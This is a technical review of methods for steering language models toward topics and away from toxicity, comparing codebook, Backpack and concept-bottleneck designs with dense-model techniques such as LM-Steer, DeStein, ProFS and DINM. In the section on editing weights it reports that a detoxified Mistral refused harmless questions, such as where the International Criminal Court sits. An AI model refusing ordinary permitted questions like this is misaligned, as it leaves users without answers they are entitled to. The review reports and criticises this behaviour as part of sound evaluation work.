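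For example, let $a = (4, 1)$, $k = 2$, and let the codes be (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). Their cosine similarities to $a$ are 0.97, 0.86 and 0.24, so the model replaces $a$ with $(2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1)$. An activation of (8, 2) gives the same result, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Each code is either on or off, and the model doesn't pass on to later layers how strongly the original activation pointed in that code's direction.

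In the models used for topic steering, every attention head has its own codebook with $k = 8$, placed before the head's output enters the residual stream. The larger model has 24 layers of 16 heads, and therefore 384 codebooks. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, while the 64 numbers a head would otherwise output take up 1,024 bits at 16-bit precision.

Finetuning minimises the sum of two losses:

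$$L = L_{LM} + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(C(a),\ \text{stopgrad}(a)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

$L_{LM}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. The second term is the mean squared error between the codebook's output $C(a)$ and its input $a$. Without this term, the codes can keep growing longer, since their length does not affect which ones the model selects. The stop-gradient ensures that the term updates only the codes, moving them towards the activations.

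Choosing the top $k$ codes is a discrete step, so it has no useful gradient. Tamkin and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, which ignores the selection when it calculates gradients. Only the chosen codes receive updates. The finished model predicts text somewhat less accurately than the same model without codebooks.

### A test with known states

To check whether codes correspond to real features, Tamkin and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of a finite-state machine. The machine has 100 numbered states and moves from each one to any of ten others with equal probability. Each transformer receives the state numbers one digit at a time, so it has to combine two digits to identify the current state.

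With one active code per codebook, many codes in the feed-forward layers responded to a single state. When such a code was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neuron for each state, set to detect the same share of that state's occurrences, reached 70.5%. Each of these layers has only 128 neurons, but the model had to distinguish 686 combinations of a state and the next digit, so it could not give each combination its own neuron.

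They then replaced the active codes in the feed-forward layers with those for another state and let the model continue. Over 500 random swaps, the predictions moved almost entirely to those for the new state. Swapping codes in just one feed-forward layer, or in all the attention heads, had much less effect. Controlling the predictions therefore requires changing the codes in several layers together.

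The codebook model in this test wrote a permitted next state only 63.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the same architecture without codebooks. Single neurons are also a weak baseline, since steering vectors use directions that combine many neurons. A linear classifier on the ordinary transformer's activations might have identified the states as well as the codebook features did.

### Steering topics with codes

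For natural text, Tamkin and colleagues used a 410-million-parameter model finetuned on Wikipedia articles and a one-layer model trained on children's stories. They looked for codes active on more than half the tokens of some text, then read examples and kept the codes that seemed to represent a topic. During generation, they switched these codes on at every token. In each affected codebook, they replaced either only the least similar of the eight active codes with the topic code, or all eight with copies of it.

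| Topic | Unsteered | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (Wikipedia model) | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Video games (Wikipedia model) | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Films (Wikipedia model) | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs (Wikipedia model) | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |
| Dragons (story model) | 2.5% | 65.0% | not reported |
| Fire (story model) | 2.5% | 100.0% | not reported |
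| Princesses (story model) | 40.0% | 87.5% | not reported |

The figures are percentages of texts that mention the topic. The one-code version for football changed 18 codes across the Wikipedia model. The codes were on from the first token, but the topic often appeared only many words later, where it fitted the sentence.

The paper does not give the number of texts behind these percentages. All are multiples of 2.5, which would fit 40 texts per condition. At that sample size, replacing one code raises the percentages for films and songs by less than 1.5 standard errors, so those increases could be due to chance. The increases from replacing all codes are far too large to be due to chance.

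A text counted as a success if it contained at least one word from a short list. The football list included "goal", "player" and "league", while the video game list contained only "game". An article about a football game would therefore count as being about video games. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), which tested steering vectors on summaries, used broader measures, including a statistical topic model's estimate of how much of a summary belongs to the target topic.

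Tamkin and colleagues did not measure fluency or side effects. They describe the steered stories as often incoherent, and one steered towards slides is about a big cake that wants to escape and explore the world. The model's small size may explain part of the incoherence, but without ratings of both steered and unsteered texts, nobody can tell how much the codes made it worse.

### Do codes remove the search for a strength?

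Tamkin and colleagues argue that substituting codes spares users from trying many strengths of a steering vector at each layer. Their own results support this only in part. If a user replaces $m$ of the eight codes with copies of a topic code $c$, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_{i \in S'} c_i + m\,c$$

where $S'$ contains the $8 - m$ codes that remain. The number $m$ therefore acts as a strength with eight settings. Tamkin and colleagues tried the lowest and the highest, and the choice changed the result for songs from 32.5% to 85%. Eight settings are easier to search than a continuous range, and a single code has a length that the later layers have learned to handle. Eight copies of one code are another matter. The model always selects eight different codes in training, so it has never processed such a sum.

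Steering vectors also have a natural default strength, $\alpha = 1$, at which an unscaled vector adds the average difference in activations between the contrasting texts. FLAS uses one fixed setting for every concept in its AxBench results. Codebook users have to find the topic codes by reading examples, which may take longer than trying a few steering strengths.

Tamkin and colleagues did not compare codes with a steering vector. They could have built one for football from the same articles, using the version of the 410-million-parameter model that they finetuned on Wikipedia without codebooks. Comparing topic and fluency scores at several values of $\alpha$ and $m$ would show whether codes steer better or are just easier to adjust.

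### Topic control in a Backpack

Hewitt and colleagues did compare topic control in an editable-by-design model with a method for dense transformers. The user of their Backpack supplies a few topic words, such as "arts" and "culture". The method scores every sense vector by how much it favours these words, relative to the word it favours most:

$$s(C) = \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{topic}} e_y^\top C}{\max_{w} e_w^\top C}$$

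It then multiplies the weight of each sense by a factor $\delta$. At medium strength, $\delta$ is 2.2 for the top fifth of all senses, 1.5 for the next fifth and 1 for the rest. A sense in the top fifth that would have added 0.5 to the logit of "painting" now adds 1.1. As the words that a sense makes more likely start to appear in the text, the method lowers that sense's $\delta$ back towards 1 so that the model doesn't keep repeating the topic words.

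The comparison method, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), uses gradients to shift a transformer's activations towards the topic during generation, which makes the method considerably slower. Hewitt and colleagues applied it to their 124-million-parameter transformer. They generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics at every strength and used a classifier to check whether each text was on topic. They measured quality with MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated texts with that of human texts and has a maximum of 1.

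| Model and strength | On topic | Share of tokens from the topic list | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unmodified | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| Transformer, PPLM 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| Transformer, PPLM 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| Transformer, PPLM 0.07 | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unmodified | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, medium | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strong | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

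The unmodified transformer wrote slightly better text than the unmodified Backpack, but the Backpack lost much less quality when steered. With about 24% of texts on topic, the Backpack scored 0.90 for quality and the transformer 0.81. At higher strengths, PPLM increasingly repeated the listed words, which helps explain its collapse in quality. The Backpack's gradual return to normal weights may account for some of its advantage, and a similar schedule might also help PPLM.

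Even at the strongest setting, nearly two thirds of the Backpack's texts were off topic. PPLM dates from 2019, and Hewitt and colleagues did not test a difference-in-means vector or a prompt that names the topic. Both would be easy to try on the same transformer. AxBench suggests that prompting would work better than the vector, although a small model without instruction tuning may respond to prompts less well than Gemma does.

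## Reducing toxic output: concept neurons and dense-model methods

Toxic output includes insults, threats, profanity and, in chatbots, instructions for causing harm. Like topic, toxicity depends on many words in a text. Side effects matter more here than in topic steering, because an editor reducing toxicity also wants harmless texts to stay the same. Concept-bottleneck models have a named toxicity neuron that an editor can adjust, whereas in a dense transformer researchers have to look for directions, attention heads or layers associated with toxicity.

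### Removing a concept from a classifier

In a concept bottleneck, every neuron of one layer stands for a named concept, and a linear layer computes the output from these neurons. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built such models for classifying text and for writing it. Their classifier for Yelp reviews has 248 concepts typical of negative or positive reviews. Sun and colleagues wrote a few of these themselves, including "Overpriced" and "Unappetizing food", and gave them to ChatGPT as examples for suggesting the rest. If $A_j$ is the activation of concept neuron $j$ and $W_{ij}$ its weight for class $i$, the score of the class is

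$$\sum_j W_{ij}A_j + b_i$$

An editor removes a concept by setting its neuron to zero. Suppose a review's negative score is 1.5 higher than its positive score, and the concept "Overpriced" adds 2.0 to the negative score. Removing the concept leaves the positive score 0.5 ahead, so the prediction changes from negative to positive.

When Sun and colleagues removed "Overpriced", 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate model, which classifies whether one text implies another, labeled 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as describing something overpriced. For "Unappetizing food", the figure was 313 of 370 (85%).

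The other 564 reviews may include some indirect complaints about prices that the judge missed. The rest are side effects, reviews that the classifier had rated negative partly because of a neuron that should not have been active. The training labels are a likely cause. A sentence-similarity model scored how well each concept matched each review, and a correction step set the scores of all negative concepts to zero in positive reviews. This step raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%, but it also trained the "Overpriced" neuron not to activate on positive reviews that complain about the price. The neuron's activation therefore reflects the reviewer's overall verdict as well as prices.

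The 79% also doesn't show that those changes were right. A classifier that ignores price complaints should still label a review negative if it also complains about rude staff. Sun and colleagues don't report the edited classifier's accuracy. They also don't say how many negative reviews overall mention overpricing, which would show how selective the edit was.

### Concept neurons in a text generator

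A few named concepts are too little information for predicting the next word. The CB-LLM for text generation therefore has an unsupervised layer, whose neurons have no assigned meaning, beside the concept layer. Both layers read the output of a finetuned Llama-3-8B, and both feed a linear output layer. With concept activations $c_j$ and unsupervised activations $u_m$, the logit of word $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \sum_j W_{yj}\,c_j + \sum_m U_{ym}\,u_m + b_y$$

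The weakness of this design is leakage, where the unsupervised layer also carries the concept. In a text about sport, the sport neuron might add 0.2 to the logit of "goal" and the unsupervised layer 2.8, so setting the neuron to zero would change very little. Training encourages leakage because it penalises large weights from the concept neurons to the vocabulary, but not from the unsupervised layer. If the penalty drives a weight to zero, changing the neuron's value cannot affect that word.

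Sun and colleagues counter leakage with adversarial training. During training, a linear classifier tries to identify the concept from the unsupervised layer's output. The unsupervised layer learns to make the classifier's probabilities $p_k$ as equal as possible by minimising

$$L_e = \sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

With two concepts, this loss is −0.06 when the classifier gives one concept a 99% probability and −0.69 when it gives each 50%. As the two components train against each other, the unsupervised layer loses the information that a linear classifier could use. Non-linear traces of the concept may remain, but the output layer is also linear and can't easily use them.

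To measure steerability, Sun and colleagues set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They measured quality by the text's perplexity under the original Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset (number of classes) | Steerability without adversarial training | Steerability with it | Perplexity without adversarial training | Perplexity with it | Perplexity of dense model |
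|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, film reviews (2) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 59.2 | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp (2) | 0.69 | 0.95 | 12.39 | 13.03 | 6.62 |
| AG News (4) | 0.52 | 0.85 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia entries (14) | 0.21 | 0.76 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training made the largest difference on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues describe steerability without it as close to random. That is fair for film reviews, but the DBpedia score without adversarial training was still above the 0.07 expected by chance with 14 equally likely classes, so the neurons had some effect.

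On Yelp, the concept model's perplexity of 13.03 is about twice the dense model's 6.62. This means Llama-3-8B gave tokens in the concept model's text about half the probability it gave tokens in the dense model's text, on a geometric average. Most of the increase comes from the bottleneck, since perplexity was already 12.39 without adversarial training. Across three base models and four datasets, the concept model had the higher perplexity in 10 of 12 comparisons, though Sun and colleagues argue that such differences hardly matter because disfluent text can reach a perplexity of about 500.

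The results table lists the dense model's steerability as "No". Sun and colleagues didn't try any steering method on that model, not even a prompt asking for a sports story, so the experiment can't show that concept neurons steer better.

The formula for the logits also shows that concept neurons, once a user has fixed them, add the same scores to the vocabulary in every context. This limits steering, because a fixed toxicity neuron cannot lower the score of "shoot" in a threat without lowering it equally in advice to a photographer. Madsen and colleagues avoid this restriction in their larger model by adding a concept's direction at earlier layers.

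### A chatbot with neurons for toxicity

For a case study on toxicity, Sun and colleagues finetuned Llama-3-8B on two datasets of harmful and harmless conversations and gave it four concept neurons. One is active when the user's question is harmless and another when it is harmful. The third makes the answer benign, and the fourth makes it toxic.

The chatbot identified harmful questions with an accuracy of 0.9996, but differences in style may have made the task easy if the harmful and harmless questions came largely from different datasets.

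The chatbot's steerability of 0.9137 measures how often the answer matched the user's setting of the response neurons. A toxic answer counts as a success when the user asked for one, so the score doesn't measure a reduction in toxicity. Sun and colleagues don't report separate scores for toxic and benign steering. If each made up half of the tests, toxic steering could have always worked while benign steering worked 83% of the time. They also don't report how often the chatbot answered safely without intervention, or whether steering made harmless answers worse.

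The design carries a risk because anyone who can change the neurons can also request toxic answers. A developer who releases the weights would also give users that control.

### Steering dense models

Most work on dense models uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 text openings from the web. *DExperts* (2021) established a common procedure. The model continues each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts 25 times, and Perspective API, an online service, rates the toxicity of every continuation from 0 to 1. Average maximum toxicity is the mean of each prompt's highest rating. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, usually defined as one rated 0.5 or more.

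These are worst-case measures. If every continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is

$$1 - 0.97^{25} \approx 53\%$$

A toxicity probability of about 50% can therefore describe a model whose individual texts are nearly all harmless.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, introduced LM-Steer, which changes the vectors that a model compares with its final activation to score the vocabulary. It replaces the vector $e_v$ of each word with $(I + \varepsilon M)e_v$, where $M$ is a learned matrix and $\varepsilon$ the strength. For a final activation $h$, the logit becomes

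$$h^\top e_v + \varepsilon\,h^\top M e_v$$

The added term depends on $h$, so the same word's score can rise in one context and fall in another. To train $M$, Han and colleagues fitted the model to non-toxic comments with a positive $\varepsilon$ and to toxic ones with a negative $\varepsilon$. They also tested a simpler method that learns one fixed offset for each word's logit, which has the same form as fixing the neurons of a CB-LLM.

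| Method on GPT-2 | Parameters | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117M | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| LM-Steer | 117M | 0.296 | 12.9% | 36.9 |
| LM-Steer | 762M | 0.249 | 8.9% | 28.3 |
| Fixed offset per word | 762M | 0.270 | 15.4% | 18.3 |
| LoRA finetuning | 762M | 0.365 | 21.0% | 21.1 |
| DExperts (adjusts logits with two extra models) | 762M | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

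LM-Steer did best on both measures of toxicity, but the fixed offset came close on average maximum toxicity and had lower perplexity. A context-independent intervention can therefore work fairly well on this benchmark, so it is a natural comparison for concept neurons.

Readers noticed much less difference. Four people compared 50 texts from LM-Steer with texts from unmodified GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's text less toxic in 24.5% of comparisons and GPT-2's less toxic in 19.0%, with ties in the rest. With about 200 judgements, chance could explain that gap. The result is not surprising if only a few percent of GPT-2's texts were toxic.

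Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, used steering vectors, made from pairs of texts as in topic steering. GPT-2 wrote 10,000 texts without a prompt, and GPT-4 rephrased the 500 most toxic in a respectful way. The average difference between the activations for 20 such pairs gave a detoxification vector $z$ for each attention head. During generation, the method changes the head's output $h$ to

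$$h + \alpha_{probe}\,\alpha\,z$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall strength and $\alpha_{probe}$ is the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses that head's output to tell toxic from non-toxic texts. Multiplying by $\alpha_{probe}$ should concentrate the change in relevant heads, but it made almost no difference on 100 test prompts. This may be partly because a classifier that only guesses still has an accuracy of 0.5, so an irrelevant head receives half the full strength.

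The test used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts:

| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 56.7% | 6.1% | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55.0% | 17.0% | 17.7 | 29.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 66.1% | 38.2% | 16.1 | 33.3 |
| MPT-7B | 50.0% | 15.7% | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 56.0% | 19.0% | 17.0 | 20.3 |

The method, DeStein, worked much better on some models than on others. With OPT-6.7B, perplexity doubled and more than a third of the prompts still led to a toxic text. With LLaMA2-13B, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 55.7% to 53.0%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about 9% of its advantage over chance. LoRA finetuning on non-toxic text lowered MMLU accuracy by the same amount but left the toxicity probability at 44%.

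### Editing weights, and refusing harmless questions

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProFS, which makes the change permanent. ProFS subtracts the activations of non-toxic texts from those of matching toxic ones. From each difference it removes the part that lies along the average activation of non-toxic text, which mostly represents common words and punctuation. It then finds the directions along which the remaining differences are largest and removes them from the second matrix of each feed-forward layer, from the middle of the network upwards, using the same kind of projection that DAMA uses to reduce gender bias. On the hardest RealToxicityPrompts, ProFS lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, while perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Without removing the part along the average activation, toxicity fell to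 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which finetunes a model to prefer one text of each pair, lowered toxicity only to 36.4% with four times as many pairs, but it hardly raised perplexity.

ProFS also works when half of the pairs are mislabeled. Swapping the texts in a pair turns their difference $t$ into $-t$, but the directions depend on $tt^\top$, which stays the same. The drawback is that the edit removes the whole axis, including whatever the model represents at its non-toxic end.

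Chatbots raise a different problem, because users can disguise harmful requests. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafeEdit, a benchmark built from 540 harmful questions and 48 attack prompts. ROME and MEMIT don't apply directly because they need a named subject, which a disguised request may lack. The paper instead introduces DINM, which takes one attack with a safe and an unsafe answer and picks the layer where the activations for the two answers are furthest apart. It then uses gradient descent to adjust that layer's second feed-forward matrix to make the safe answer more likely, with a KL term on an ordinary question to limit side effects.

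DINM also appends a short instruction to every request. The average share of safe answers, over the edited attack and four kinds of new input, shows how much each part contributes:

| Version | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Instruction without an edit | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Edit without the instruction | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Instruction and edit to a random layer | 80.3 | 67.9 |
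| Instruction and edit to the chosen layer | 88.6 | 96.6 |

For Mistral, the instruction alone produced half of the total gain, and adding an edit to a random layer made the model slightly less safe. The choice of layer mattered in this test, whereas causal tracing did not matter in the experiments of Hase and colleagues. Wang and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their suggestion that DINM erases toxic regions while finetuning merely avoids them. By their own measure, the edit reduced the toxicity of the chosen region by only 2.72%.

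The edited Mistral sometimes refused harmless questions. Asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, it apologised and said it had no opinions. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%, and its answers became repetitive. DPO and ordinary finetuning did far worse in a related test, with accuracies of 6.1% and 10.3%. The drop is so large that these baselines may have been poorly tuned. None of these scores measures how often a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, where over-refusal would be most likely.

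### Choosing where and when to intervene

The closest equivalent of a concept neuron in a dense transformer is a neuron that happens to respond to toxic text. *Whispering Experts* (2024) finds such neurons by testing how well each one alone separates toxic from non-toxic sentences. Earlier researchers used the same kind of search and found that raising the neurons' activations could introduce a concept, but setting them to zero did not remove it. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck, since other neurons can also carry the concept. *Redefining Experts* describes interventions on single neurons as unstable, dependent on context and often harmful to language ability.

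Several newer methods act on larger parts of the model. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reduced Mistral's toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts by reversing the sign of the outputs of 8 to 32 attention heads. Reversing random heads tended to leave toxicity unchanged or increase it. *CausalDetox* (2026) steers selected heads and gives examples in which Llama-3-8B continues a sentence without the toxic content instead of refusing. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) intervenes on a subspace of the model's activations and reports that models such as GPT-J largely kept their scores on general tasks.

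Another way to protect harmless text is to steer only when the text so far is toxic. Existing methods that decide this at each token gave a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity than constant steering. *GAPS* (2026) adds a separate decision for each dimension of the activation. With this addition, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 kept a noticeably higher MMLU score at equal toxicity. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3, all the methods had similar MMLU scores over most of the range.

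### Harmless text about minority groups

Steering only in toxic contexts does not protect harmless text that the detector mistakes for toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four older detoxification methods on GPT-2 medium, using harmless tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English, and tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM, the gradient-based method that Hewitt and colleagues compared with the Backpack, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minority identities. The rise in loss was therefore about twice as large on the latter (1.46 nats compared with 0.74).

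Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African-American English and white-aligned English. Before any intervention, perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on white-aligned English. With GeDi, another method, at its highest strength, it was almost 400 times as high. Human raters also found that the detoxified models changed the subject more often after prompts in African-American English.

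Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training labels. Many toxic comments target minorities, and annotators often misjudge African-American English as toxic, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. LM-Steer trains on the same collection of comments, and DeStein selects its toxic texts with Perspective API, so both methods could inherit the problem. Standard toxicity scores would not reveal it, since a model that avoids mentioning Muslims can still get a good score.

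A concept bottleneck could inherit the same bias, but an editor could look for it before using the model. The output weights of the toxic-response neuron show how much the neuron raises each word's score. If "Muslim" has a large weight, suppressing the neuron to reduce toxicity will also suppress that word. Sun and colleagues list the highest-weighted words for news and encyclopedia topics, but not for toxicity.

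### What a common test would need

No study appears to score a CB-LLM and a dense-model detoxification method on the same benchmark. The toxicity chatbot has results only on its own test set, while the dense-model methods use RealToxicityPrompts or SafeEdit. Even scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable across papers. Han and colleagues report a perplexity of 32.4 for *DExperts* on the large GPT-2, while Li and colleagues report 74.4, but the two groups used different prompts and different models to compute perplexity.

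The toxicity scores are also hard to reproduce because the developers of Perspective API have retrained it without notice. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026. A new comparison would have to rescore every method's texts with one classifier that other researchers can download and keep.

The models should be a CB-LLM and an ordinary Llama-3-8B finetuned on the same texts, with the same toxicity labels available for both. Another suitable pair already exists in *MONET*, for which Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 262,144 small components per layer and dense models of similar size on the same amount of text. They report that the model with small components can be edited to reduce toxicity.

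The test should plot toxicity against fluency at several intervention strengths and include harmless questions, text in minority dialects and mentions of minority groups. The methods tested on the dense model should include a plain instruction and a fixed offset per word. If the offset did as well as the concept neurons, the bottleneck would make toxicity easier to inspect but not to reduce.

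## Steering an 8-billion-parameter model built around concepts

Sun and colleagues' toxicity chatbot gained its four concept neurons through finetuning. The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with 33,732 named concepts from the start. It appears to be the largest generative model of this kind with published steering results. Guide Labs released it in February 2026 with the post *Steerling-8B*. Madsen and colleagues, who developed the model, later described how they trained it. They also ran the main evaluation of its steering.

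### How the model splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next token. It writes in blocks of 64 masked positions. Each run of the network fills in the position with the most confident prediction, until the block is complete.

After the last transformer layer, a concept module splits the final activation $h$ into three parts:

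$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The number $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is the activation of named concept $i$, and $K_i$ is a vector that the model learns for that concept. The sum $\hat u$ works the same way for 101,196 further concepts that have no labels and that the model works out for itself. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Since the output layer is linear, the logit of any word $y$ splits in the same way:

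$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\,U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

If "tenant" has a logit of 5.0, for example, a concept for landlord and tenant law might contribute 2.5, the unlabelled concepts 1.9 and the residual 0.6.

This split is always exact because the model computes the residual as $h - \hat k - \hat u$, so the three parts add up to $h$ whatever the concepts are. Arbitrary vectors in a dense transformer would give an equally exact split, with a larger residual. The split is informative because the concepts account for most of the prediction and their names describe them accurately, both of which depend on training.

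An automatic system called Atlas supplied the names and the training labels. The labels show which concepts occur in a short passage, but not at which tokens. The model therefore combines its activations into the probability that concept $c$ occurs at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Ten tokens with an activation of 0.2 each give a probability of 89%. Training compares this probability with the label. Another loss teaches the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and a third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also drops the residual at random to keep the model from relying on it too much. In the finished base model, named and unlabelled concepts together supply 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a logit, but that figure doesn't show how much comes from the named ones.

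### Adding and suppressing a concept

To steer towards concept $c$, Madsen and colleagues scale its vector to length 1, $e_c = K_c/\|K_c\|$, and add it at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \gamma\,e_c$$

Steering at a position stops once the model has filled it in. Apart from the source of the vector, the method works like steering vectors in a dense transformer, so its effect also depends on the context.

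The same strength $\gamma$ can affect the output much more for one concept than for another. Madsen and colleagues therefore set it from the largest change that the vector can make to any logit:

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\,e_c^\top W_y}$$

With a target $\tau$ of 4, a concept whose vector raises the score of its most affected word by 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 8, and one that raises it by 2 gets a strength of 2. The user doesn't have to search for a strength for each concept, but the calculation relies on a single word. If a concept's vector strongly raises the score of one odd word fragment, the scores of all the useful words rise only slightly. The target is also only nominal, because it describes one addition just before the output layer, while steering adds the vector at several layers.

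Suppression uses a negative $\gamma$ together with a direct change to the logits. The obvious change is to subtract a multiple of $a_v = e_c^\top W_v$ from the logit of each word $v$. But $a_v$ is negative for some words, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing in this way, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore subtract only the positive values:

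$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v - s\,\max(0,\,a_v)$$

Suppose $s$ is 1, and $a_v$ is 2 for "publisher" and −1.5 for "breakpoints". Plain subtraction lowers "publisher" by 2 and raises "breakpoints" by 1.5, while the gated version leaves "breakpoints" unchanged. As with the fixed neurons of a CB-LLM, neither version takes the context into account.

### Steering after pretraining

Madsen and colleagues first tested steering on a late checkpoint from pretraining, which covered 1.2 trillion tokens. The table compares its scores for concept and quality, each from 0 to 2, with those of later versions of the model:

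| Version | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| The same with steering training, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final base model, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

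Steering the pretrained model lowered the quality of the text and was unreliable. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, a problem that Madsen and colleagues link to less frequent concepts.

Steering harmed quality less than the comparison with prompting suggests. Steered text scored only 0.14 below unsteered text, while prompting raised the score by 0.48, presumably because a label and a description gave the model more to write about. The gain from prompting therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the gap between the two methods.

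Madsen and colleagues put both problems down to the fact that pretraining never injected a concept's vector, so the model had no reason to learn how to use one. The design of the concept module makes this plausible. It detects a concept with one set of weights and represents it in the output with another, the vector $K_c$. Suppose the detector for concept $c$ takes the product of $h$ with a vector $d_c$. Adding $\gamma K_c$ to $h$ changes that product by

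$$\gamma\,d_c^\top K_c$$

which is zero if the two vectors are at right angles, however large $\gamma$ is. No loss in pretraining directly requires them to line up. AxBench found a similar gap in dense models, where directions that detected a concept very well were often poor at producing it.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), an earlier Guide Labs publication, tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and reported a concept score of 0.783, a quality score of 1.371 and a harmonic mean of 0.997. It explained the model's steerability differently, attributing it to the linear architecture, in which every logit is an explicit function of the concepts. But the pretrained checkpoint had this architecture too, and it still steered unreliably. An exact split of the logits shows how a given activation produces them, but it doesn't determine how the earlier layers will react when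 someone changes their input, so it can't guarantee that an intervention will work.

### Training the model to respond

Madsen and colleagues then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, a stage they call mid-training, and placed four short steering phases near its start. Each phase was one pass through about 400 million tokens, so together they made up only about 1% of the stage. The labels for this text show which individual tokens express a concept. The training procedure masks some of these tokens, injects the concept's vector at their positions and adds two losses. If $I$ is the set of injected positions, the first loss is

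$$L_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I}\log k_{c,t}$$

The loss trains the concept module to detect the injected concept. It is 3.0 when the activation is 0.05 and falls to 0.1 when the activation is 0.9.

A detected concept can still fail to show up in the text, so the other loss rewards the model for giving probability to a set of words $T_c$ that are typical of the concept:

$$L_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I}\log\frac{\sum_{y \in T_c}e^{\ell_{t,y}}}{\sum_{y}e^{\ell_{t,y}}}$$

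Madsen and colleagues choose these words by dividing each word's frequency in passages about the concept by its frequency in all the text. If "landlord" makes up 0.5% of the words in passages about tenancy law and 0.01% overall, its ratio is 50, while the ratio for "the" is close to 1. They keep the ordinary training loss on during these phases, so the model also has to predict the actual text while the vector is present.

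In a comparison of 10-billion-token mid-training runs with and without the steering phases, the phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189. Accuracy rose on some of the five general benchmarks and fell on others, by at most 1.6 percentage points. After the steering phases, a single injection at a strength of 1 was enough to activate the target concept.

The text quality score rose by 15%, but the concept score rose by only 3%. The ordinary loss trains the model to write normal text around an injected vector, so it may have mattered as much as the two new losses. The experiment uses all three together, so it can't separate their effects.

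The model's lack of exposure to injection also explains only part of its original weakness. The 10 billion tokens of training without steering phases had already raised the harmonic mean from 1.020 to 1.088, about 40% of the total improvement. That training used a different data mixture with more mathematics, which may simply have made the model better at writing. Each result comes from a single training run with no reported margin of error, so these shares are uncertain.

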